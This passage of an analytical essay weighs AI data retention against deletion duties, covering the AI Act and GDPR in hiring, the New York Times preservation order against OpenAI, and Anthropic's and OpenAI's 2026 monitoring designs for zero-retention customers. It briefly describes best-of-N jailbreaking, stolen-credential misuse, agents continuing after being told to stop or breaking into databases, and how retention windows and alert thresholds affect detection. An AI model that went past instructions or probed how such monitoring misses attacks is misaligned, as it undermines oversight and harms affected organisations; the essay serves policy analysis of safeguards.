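The most sensible way to reconcile the two laws is to apply each to a different question. The AI Act requires that a log exist and be kept for at least six months. The GDPR sets no shorter limit for such logs, and its exception for legal obligations suggests that the employer shouldn't delete them early in response to an erasure request. The GDPR then governs what personal data the log may contain, who may use it, and when the employer must delete it after the minimum has passed. This reading gives both laws some effect, whereas letting every erasure request override the six-month minimum would make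 it almost optional. No court has had to rule on this reading, because the logging duties haven't begun.

### A rejected applicant asks for erasure

Suppose a woman applies for a job on 1 March 2028. The employer's AI system scores her application that day, and a recruiter rejects her on 10 March. On 3 April she asks the employer to erase everything it holds about her. Under the reading above, different rules apply to different parts of her file.

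| Item | Rule that decides | How long the employer may or must keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Application and CV | GDPR right to erasure, with its exception for legal claims | If needed to defend a discrimination claim, until the deadline for bringing one; otherwise it must delete them now |
| Log of the score and the recruiter's decision | AI Act, Articles 12 and 26 | At least until 1 September 2028 for the score and 10 September for the decision |
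| Notes about her in the agent's stored memory | GDPR right to erasure | It must delete them without undue delay |
| Copy saved for future vacancies with her consent | GDPR right to erasure | Until she withdraws consent, which her request does |
| Record of her request | GDPR accountability duty | As long as it may have to prove that it complied |

The deadline for a discrimination claim depends on the country. A distant deadline doesn't allow the employer to keep using her CV for other purposes, because the exception covers only the claim.

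The log could identify her by a number instead of her name, with the list that connects numbers to names stored elsewhere under tighter access. The log would still count as personal data while the employer held that list, but an engineer looking for faults in the scoring wouldn't learn who she was. This works less well if the log contains the full text of her CV, because her career history may identify her anyway. The employer could instead log only the features that affected the score, but an investigator might then be unable to check whether the system had read the CV correctly.

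The agent's notes create a similar difficulty. Suppose the agent noted after an earlier application that the applicant seemed "weak on teamwork", then read that note before scoring her again. An investigator would need the note to explain the score. The employer can delete it from the agent's stored memory, so that it can't harm a third application, and keep a copy in a log the agent can't read. The unflattering remark would still stay on file for several more months.

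The software vendor has the same six-month duty for any logs under its control. The employer must normally also tell the vendor about the erasure request. If the vendor has trained a model on her application, deleting the vendor's copy won't remove what the model learned from it, and it is doubtful whether unlearning would satisfy the GDPR.

The applicant may also benefit if some of the data are kept. If she suspects discrimination, the score and the recruiter's decision are evidence for her as well as for the employer. The GDPR lets her ask for a copy of her data before requesting erasure. Under Article 18, she can also have the employer restrict its use of data that it no longer needs but she needs for a legal claim. The employer must then keep the data but can do little else with them.

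If she had made her request in December 2026, the AI Act wouldn't yet have obliged the employer to keep the log, so the employer would have needed another reason to keep it, such as a likely legal claim. Until the end of 2027, applicants therefore have a stronger right to delete the evidence of how an AI system judged them, so regulators can be less sure of finding it.

### The order to keep deleted chats

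European law sets most retention periods in advance. American courts rely more on litigation holds, which stop deletion once a lawsuit has begun. The largest test of this approach for AI records came in a copyright case.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers brought similar cases. They alleged that OpenAI had trained its models on their articles and that ChatGPT reproduced the articles for users. Records of ChatGPT's answers could show how often it did so.

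In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything and asked whether it could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. On 13 May, after the publishers argued that the number of deleted conversations was significant, she ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, *Order*, 2025).

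The order affected people with Free, Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It also covered businesses that used OpenAI's models through its API, which lets other software call a model. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. Businesses with a zero data retention agreement were also unaffected, because under that agreement OpenAI never stores their prompts or answers.

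The publishers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get round a newspaper's paywall were more likely than other users to delete their chats. If so, the chats that OpenAI kept would make copying look rarer than it was.

OpenAI (2025) formally objected that the publishers had no evidence for this, and that the tens of billions of conversations it already kept were more than enough for a representative sample. It said people told ChatGPT about their relationships, finances and illnesses, and relied on its promise to delete these chats within 30 days. It also said the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data would be irrelevant to their claims.

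That percentage is less decisive than it sounds, because in every ten billion conversations the remaining 0.006% could amount to 600,000. A sample of saved chats, however large, also can't show whether the deleted ones were different. OpenAI had a much better argument about the API. Businesses couldn't choose individual API logs to delete, so the theory that people were deleting chats to hide what they had done didn't apply to them, but Wang still kept the API under the order.

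On 26 June, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be infringing copyright. This is a low standard of proof for keeping millions of people's deleted conversations. One argument for a low standard is that a court can lift a preservation order that turns out to be unnecessary, but it can't restore destroyed evidence.

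Wang had asked for a way to find out whether chats marked for deletion differed from the rest, and in May she endorsed OpenAI's proposal to compare samples. This smaller test might have settled the question, but she left the full order in place while it went ahead. The results appear in a later court filing by the publishers but are redacted in the public version.

### What happened to the saved chats

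OpenAI's duty to keep saving deleted data ended on 26 September 2025 under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 listed websites, most of them apparently news sites, wherever the users were.

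In October 2025 OpenAI told users that it still held some data from April to September. It probably had April data because a chat deleted in mid-April could still have been within its 30-day window when the order arrived. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the data, and only to meet legal obligations. It said it would not give the data to the Times or the court "at this time".

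The order covered Europeans' deleted chats for more than four months before they were exempted. In its notice, OpenAI raised the question of whether the order violated the GDPR, but answered only that it had to follow the law. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only those under EU law or the law of an EU member state, so an American court order wouldn't qualify by itself. OpenAI could instead have relied on the exception for legal claims, but it would then have had to show that it needed to keep so many people's chats for those claims.

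Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, this sample excluded deleted and temporary chats. Stein confirmed the order on 5 January 2026 and rejected OpenAI's attempt to supply only the conversations that involved the publishers' work (National Law Review, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, 2026). *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reports that the publishers then asked for potentially millions of deleted chats.

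The 20 million chats also show how removing personal details can ruin a record. When OpenAI first supplied them in December 2025, an AI tool had made over 19 billion redactions. Wang estimated that there were more than a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. In March Wang put off a decision on penalties and ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

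In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. The News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that the company kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order. They say these deletions forced it to replace more than a million conversations in the sample of 20 million, and that a processing error led it to replace 731,402 more. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat the missing logs as proof that ChatGPT systematically reproduced their articles. If the court agrees, deleting the logs may hurt OpenAI more than keeping them would have. OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

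OpenAI has since used the sample in its defence, saying in a brief of 23 October that its expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million chats, or about one per 830,000 chats (summarised in PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). If the sample is sound, this suggests that copying was rare in the chats people kept. It doesn't test the publishers' original suspicion, because the sample left out deleted chats. At the start of November, the publishers, who are asserting rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling on whether they could win without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

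### Meeting both duties

In the hiring case, the duties to delete and to keep records are mostly compatible. The employer can give each part of the file its own purpose, readers and deletion date. It can stop the agent from using the applicant's data at once, let a few people consult the log for six months or more, and then delete the log too. The applicant asked for everything to be erased immediately and won't get that, so the employer should tell her what it is keeping, why, and until when.

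OpenAI handled the preserved chats similarly. It stored them separately and let only one team access them, for one purpose. This reduced the risk to users, but OpenAI had promised to delete the chats. Someone who deletes a chat about an illness may care more about whether it still exists than about who can read it.

Separation works best when the company knows beforehand which records it will need, but a lawsuit can require records that nobody planned to keep. Keeping everything in case of a lawsuit would defeat the purpose of storage limitation. But companies that kept deleting on schedule after a lawsuit began could destroy the evidence against them, so a court has to be able to suspend deletion. It should suspend as little as possible and set a date for reviewing the decision. The order against OpenAI did neither at first, since it covered nearly all consumer chats "until further order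 of the Court".

The same problem could arise in hiring. Applicants who suspect unfair treatment may be more likely to demand erasure than those who got the job. If the employer deleted their log entries immediately, the logs would lack many of the worst cases when someone checked the system for discrimination. Requiring logs to be kept for at least six months, regardless of erasure requests, prevents this during that period. Some kinds of bias may take longer to notice, so the employer could keep statistics that no longer identify anyone after the logs are deleted.

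Courts can write narrower orders if companies can search their own logs. OpenAI told Wang that it had no tool to search a large set of conversations for the publishers' articles and that building one would be slow and expensive. The publishers allege that it already had such tools and had used them. If they are right, OpenAI could have kept the conversations that contained the publishers' text and deleted the rest on time. An automated search of everyone's chats during the normal 30 days would still have intruded on their privacy, particularly for chats they had asked to delete, but it would have exposed far less than storing all of them for months.

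## Whether monitoring can work when the provider keeps no data

The court's order didn't affect OpenAI's business customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because OpenAI keeps none of their prompts or answers. Banks, hospitals and law firms value this arrangement because thieves and courts can't get data from a provider that doesn't have it. But the provider also can't check old requests for signs of misuse. In 2026 Anthropic decided this was too dangerous with its strongest models. Many of its customers objected, and OpenAI offered them an alternative.

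### The dispute from June to November

From 9 June, Anthropic required businesses using its new Mythos-class models to accept 30-day retention of their prompts and answers. These models included Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Fable 5, which has the same underlying model with extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the rule applied on every platform that offered them. The rule did not affect consumers, whose chats Anthropic already kept, or businesses that stayed with other Claude models. A customer with zero data retention (ZDR) could turn retention on for one workspace and keep ZDR in the rest. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* says the company might access data in that workspace for safety and security purposes.

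Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models with questions it keeps secret, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the questions. For regulated firms, the trouble was largely contractual. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify all its clients, amend its contracts and satisfy its own rules on storage and auditing. The GDPR allows a company to keep personal data for as long as a stated purpose requires, so Willing's report that storing proprietary data in this way violates the GDPR is too strong as a general statement.

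In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and might damage its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. But it called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

OpenAI, by contrast, announced on 19 August that it would keep offering ZDR with its most capable models, and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI agrees with Anthropic that some serious risks appear only when several interactions are viewed together, but objects that many organisations can't let a provider hold sensitive content without breaking their security obligations or their promises to the people they serve. OpenAI planned to start the rollout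 and publish a technical white paper in September. The paper doesn't seem to have appeared publicly by early December, although OpenAI may have given it to customers.

On 1 September Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), under which customers store the data themselves. Anthropic had designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks, so the work must have begun well before OpenAI's preview. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with ordinary ZDR. The rollout began on 23 November, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026), and EFS is now in public beta.

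Under EFS, Anthropic no longer holds the prompts and answers, but they still have to exist for the monitoring to work, although news reports described the change as Anthropic dropping its retention requirement.

### Misuse that no single request reveals

A monitor that checks each request separately can catch one that is dangerous in itself, such as a request for help making a weapon, but it does worse when every request has an innocent explanation. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Together, the questions might point to a cyberattack, but they might also come from an engineer whose job is to prevent one, so the pattern only justifies a closer look.

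Stolen passwords cause a similar problem. A thief using an employee's account may send requests that look like ordinary work. A change in how the account is used can reveal the thief, but a monitor can't notice that change without some record of what was normal. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers.

Sometimes the evidence of misuse is the repetition of a request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one of them. A single refusal looks like a safeguard working properly unless the reviewer can also see the hundreds of other attempts. Larger operations can divide the work among several agents and carry stolen credentials from one session to the next, as happened in the campaign against roughly fifty organisations described in Anthropic's September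 threat report.

OpenAI also wants to detect cases where the agent, rather than the user, is at fault, such as when it carries on after someone has told it to stop. The agent's next action may look quite normal to a monitor that hasn't seen the instruction.

Even with ZDR, a monitor can usually read the earlier part of a conversation, because applications tend to resend it with each new message. The monitor needs storage mainly to connect separate sessions and accounts, or to recover something that the application has cut from the context.

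### What a longer window catches, and what it exposes

In a hypothetical example, a company's 2,000 employees send a model 10,000 requests a day. A thief is using one employee's account, and every ten days one of the thief's requests produces a weak signal, something slightly unusual that proves nothing by itself. The monitor raises an alarm when the data it can access includes five weak signals from the same account.

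| Retention window | Most signals from the thief visible before any alarm | Result | Stored requests a breach would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 1 | No alarm | 0 |
| 30 days | 3 | No alarm | 300,000 |
| 60 days | 5 | Alarm 40 days after the first signal | 600,000 |

If k signals arrive d days apart, the first and last are (k − 1) × d days apart, and the window W has to be longer than that:

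W > (k − 1)d = (5 − 1) × 10 = 40 days

In this case, 30 days of retention puts 300,000 requests at risk and catches nothing that ZDR would have missed. It would be worth having against a faster thief. If the signals came every five days, the fifth would arrive 20 days after the first, within the 30-day window. The right retention period therefore depends on how quickly real misuse unfolds. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued for keeping data "for a meaningful period of time" but never explained why that period should be 30 days.

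A longer window also produces more false alarms. Suppose each honest employee sets off a weak signal by chance about once every 60 days. The expected number of honest employees over the threshold on a typical day is

2,000 × P(N ≥ 5), where N follows a Poisson distribution with mean W/60

This gives about 0.3 employees for a 30-day window and about 7 for a 60-day window. Doubling the window doubles the exposed requests but multiplies false alarms by about 21. The company could require more signals before raising an alarm, but the thief would then go unnoticed for longer.

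The breach figures cover only the data in storage when the intruder arrives. An intruder who stays can collect new requests every day, and zero data retention does not protect requests from someone who breaks into the live system while it is processing them.

The monitor could keep much less data by storing the weak signals and discarding the requests. Over 60 days, the honest employees would generate about 2,000 short labels, compared with 600,000 stored requests, and five labels from the thief's account would still raise the alarm. Anthropic already has data it could use for something like this. Even under plain ZDR, it retains the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that check requests for misuse, to enforce its rules.

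But on the day of the alarm, about eight accounts would be over the threshold, and the labels couldn't show which one the thief was using. Someone would have to read the requests or ask the employees. The company also couldn't search September's requests for a kind of attack it first learned about in October.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. He thinks the two companies disagree about how much of the original content a provider needs in addition to the signals, and about where the evidence for an investigation should be kept.

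### How Private Safety Processing works

A customer's request first goes through the automated checks that OpenAI already runs on each interaction. The customer then keeps the prompt and the answer on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI is also developing a version in which OpenAI would store the content, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff would have no copy of the keys.

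Automated systems analyze related interactions together to look for patterns. If they find one, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff can't read the content even after an alert, so the customer has to investigate using its own records. A customer that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can send it the relevant conversations as part of an appeal.

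OpenAI makes one exception to ZDR. It keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material and has people review them, because American law requires the company to report apparent cases.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

EFS also begins by checking each request as it arrives. The prompts and answers, which Anthropic's *API and data retention* calls "Sealed Safety Data", then go to the customer's own cloud account. The customer encrypts this data with its own keys, decides who can open it and logs each access. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy once the transfer is complete.

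Reports differ on how long the customer must keep the data. Europa Press reports a 30-day requirement, while The Stack says customers follow their own retention policies. Both may be right if 30 days is the minimum, which would match the general rule for these models in Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

Automated systems analyse a "rolling window" of this traffic. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement how long the window is. The systems look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by breaking into an internal database. On Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data never leave its environment.

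When the system finds something, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can collect it from their storage or feed it into the software they use for other security alerts. The team then looks up the conversations itself. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that many firms wanted their own people to do this, because strict rules govern who may read privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety.

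Anthropic's exceptions are less clear than OpenAI's. Its documentation has a section on what it may retain regardless of the arrangement. If its automated systems flag a chat, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years, even for customers with ZDR. The section doesn't explain how this applies to EFS, where Anthropic is supposed to have no copy to keep, so customers should ask before signing.

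| | 30-day retention | Plain ZDR at Anthropic | Private Safety Processing | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where prompts and answers are stored | With Anthropic or the cloud company | Nowhere, once the answer is sent | With the customer; a planned version stores them with OpenAI | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who controls the keys | Anthropic, unless an eligible customer opts to | Nobody, as there is no stored content | The customer | The customer |
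| What automated systems read | Many requests together | Each request separately | Related requests together | A rolling window of requests |
| What the provider's staff can see | Flagged content, through logged access | Classifier results and any flagged content | Category and severity of an alert | No conversation content |
| Who reviews an alert | A small group at Anthropic | Anthropic | The customer, though OpenAI can act on the signal | The customer |
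| What the provider may keep longer | Flagged content and whatever the law requires | The same | Images of suspected child abuse | Unclear for flagged content |

Customers who use EFS also can't submit large batches of requests for later processing or use Claude Managed Agents, the Anthropic service whose memory versions would have helped to trace the misdirected payment. A firm that chooses EFS for privacy therefore has to build its own history of what its agents remembered.

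### Moving the records to someone else

Anthropic told customers that EFS would give them "complete privacy", the same as ZDR. The obvious objection is that EFS keeps each prompt on a server for weeks, whereas plain ZDR does not keep it after the answer. This matters to the people whose details appear in the prompts, such as a hospital's patients, because someone still has a copy of their data.

The companies' best reply is that the customer usually has the information already. If a hospital asks Claude to summarise a patient's notes, those notes are already in the hospital's files, so a log of the request adds little to what a thief could find there. Customers also told Anthropic they wanted their data under their own keys and access rules. Munish Kumar Sharma, head of information security at Wells Fargo, said the bank keeps "custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection".

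Spreading the records out also limits the damage from any one breach. If a thousand customers each stored the 300,000 requests in the invented example with the provider, a single break-in could expose 300 million requests. A thief would have to break into a thousand systems to get them all if each customer kept its own. Some of those systems would be less secure than the provider's, though, so break-ins might be more frequent.

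The reply is weaker for material that the customer wouldn't otherwise have written down. An employee might ask an assistant to help word a complaint about a manager, and the employer would hold a copy of every draft. Keeping the log from the AI company gives it to the organisation the employee least wants to read it. Employers could limit access to the security team, but the design doesn't require them to.

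*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed whether logs on a customer's servers could be obtained in a lawsuit against the AI company. A court could presumably order the customer to produce the logs, at least when the customer is a party to the case. In a dispute like the one between the publishers and OpenAI, the publishers would have to pursue thousands of businesses separately. This would protect users from a single order covering everyone's logs, but it could also leave the publishers unable to get the evidence.

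The same article objects that "our employees can't see it" doesn't mean that "our systems can't see it". Encryption protects a file in storage, but a monitor has to read it in plain text. The customer therefore has to trust whoever wrote and runs the monitor to send back only the alert.

Customers can check part of this. Anthropic says that when a customer manages its own encryption key, every operation Anthropic performs with that key appears in the customer's cloud audit log. The log would show unexpected access, but not what the software did with the text after it was decrypted.

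Two tools may make better checks possible, according to *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the team building private infrastructure at OpenAI. Confidential computing shields data from a machine's operator even while a program is using them, and remote attestation lets others verify which program the machine is running. Tetali argues that such tools can give firmer guarantees than a written policy. The remaining difficulties include appeals, incidents and software updates. A monitor has to change as attackers do, and someone has to check each new version. OpenAI's preview doesn't mention whether Private Safety Processing uses either tool.

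### When the customer is the problem

Both designs send the details of an alert to the customer, which works well when the customer is the victim. If an employee's password has been stolen, a bank wants to know immediately. Its security team can find out in minutes whether the employee sent the requests, whereas someone at Anthropic would have to guess.

Monitoring that sends alerts to the customer works badly if the customer is responsible for the misuse. A company set up to run scams won't investigate itself. Even in an honest company, an alert may reach the person who caused it, particularly in a small company where one person handles both AI and security. Customers must also staff the alert queue themselves, as Help Net Security notes, and a customer without enough staff to read its alerts might ignore them.

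OpenAI has the stronger answer to this objection. Because it learns the category and severity of each alert, it can suspend an account without the customer's cooperation, but it would be acting on very little information. A security company that legitimately tests clients' defences could set off severe alerts every week, and OpenAI couldn't tell it from a criminal unless the company chose to share its conversations. OpenAI would have to decide when to suspend customers that refuse, since always doing so would make sharing hardly voluntary and never doing so would let criminals avoid suspension by refusing.

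Anthropic's announcement describes flags that go directly to the customer and doesn't mention a copy for Anthropic. According to the company's *Covered Models* page, its checks on each request and its enforcement systems still apply to customers using ZDR during the transition, and it may withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse. But Anthropic considered those checks inadequate in June. If it learns nothing from a Safety Case, it can catch a dishonest customer only by the older method.

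Vetting reduces the risk. ZDR requires approval, and Anthropic offered the transitional version only for customers' own internal business applications. A large bank is unlikely to be a front for criminals. Vetting is harder for products that resell access to Claude, because the maker may know little about its users. Anthropic allows some of these makers to offer ZDR to their own eligible business customers, under agreed terms.

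Neither company has explained publicly whether its system can link activity across customers. Anthropic justified retaining data partly by the need to correlate it across accounts. Because each customer's content is stored separately under separate keys, comparing conversations would require some information to leave that storage. OpenAI could at least compare the categories and times of the alerts it receives. Storing data with the provider makes it easier to link activity across customers, and moving the data to customers may have given up some of that advantage.

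### What outsiders can check

Neither company's announcement includes a detection rate, and there are no published figures for how many attacks 30-day retention has caught, how many ZDR would have missed, or how many alerts are false. The companies may be able to combine ZDR with effective monitoring, as they promise, but the public cannot test this. By early September, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or the criteria it uses to judge something unsafe.

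The companies have some reason to keep the criteria secret, since detailed rules would help the people they are trying to catch. But they could publish detection rates without revealing the criteria. A company could hide simulated campaigns in test traffic, then report what share its monitor caught with windows of different lengths and how many false alarms it raised.

Outside researchers could run such a test without seeing any customer's data. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. If these assessors examine Private Safety Processing and publish their findings, they will answer much of the objection that outsiders have to take the company's word.

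Monitoring systems that leave the provider with no data couldn't replace what researchers learn from real misuse. Anthropic's September threat report describes operations across seven areas of harm, in detail that other companies and governments can use. Accounts like these depend on someone at the provider reading what the attackers wrote. With the new systems, the customer has that material and may prefer not to publicise that criminals used its account. Providers could make sharing easier, for instance by publishing cases without naming the customer.

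Anthropic may already have useful evidence about the value of retention. Since September, some businesses have used Fable models with plain ZDR while others have used the same models with 30-day retention. Anthropic could compare how much misuse was discovered in each group, including misuse that victims noticed first. The comparison would be imperfect because Anthropic chose which businesses were eligible for plain ZDR, presumably preferring those it trusted, and because attacks that nobody noticed can't be counted. But it would be better than the present evidence, which consists of plausible examples.

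In August, Anthropic called retention essential, but during the transition that began in September it let eligible customers do without it, months before the replacement was ready. It may have judged that trusted businesses using Fable internally were safe enough. That would be reasonable, but it would mean the June rule was broader than necessary. Or commercial pressure may have led it to accept a risk it still considered serious. Anthropic describes the transition as a way to make the change smooth, which fits either explanation.

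### How much the provider has forgotten

In all of these arrangements, the model itself can forget a conversation completely. The provider doesn't train on the conversation without permission, so the weights stay the same, and the text leaves the context when the session ends. The model could later read only what the customer keeps in stored memory.

The provider's forgetting is only partial. With EFS or Private Safety Processing, its staff can't read an old conversation, and anyone who breaks into its storage finds either nothing or encrypted files. That is an improvement over 30-day retention, but the monitoring software can still read the conversation, and a request from three weeks ago may help set off an alarm today. By the standard of functional deletion that Jarin and colleagues proposed for assistants, a provider that runs the monitor hasn't forgotten the request until the monitor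 can no longer access it. The term "zero data retention" is therefore misleading about what the provider's systems can do with the data, although it accurately describes where the data are stored.

How much this matters depends on what the customer fears. A law firm that mainly wants to keep strangers from reading its clients' files gets most of the protection of plain ZDR. A firm that wants no record anywhere gets much less. If a weaker model is good enough for its work, that firm would do better with one that Anthropic still offers under plain ZDR.

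None of these options is open to ordinary consumers. Axios reports that OpenAI's ZDR controls don't apply to people with Free, Plus, Go or Pro accounts, and Anthropic keeps its consumers' chats too. The new designs would also be hard to extend to consumers. The woman with the peanut allergy could in principle keep her own encrypted chat history on her phone and give a monitor access to it. But she has no security department, so any alert about her account would go to her. That would help if someone had stolen her password, but if she were planning a crime, the alert would warn her that she had been detected while she controlled the only copy of the evidence.
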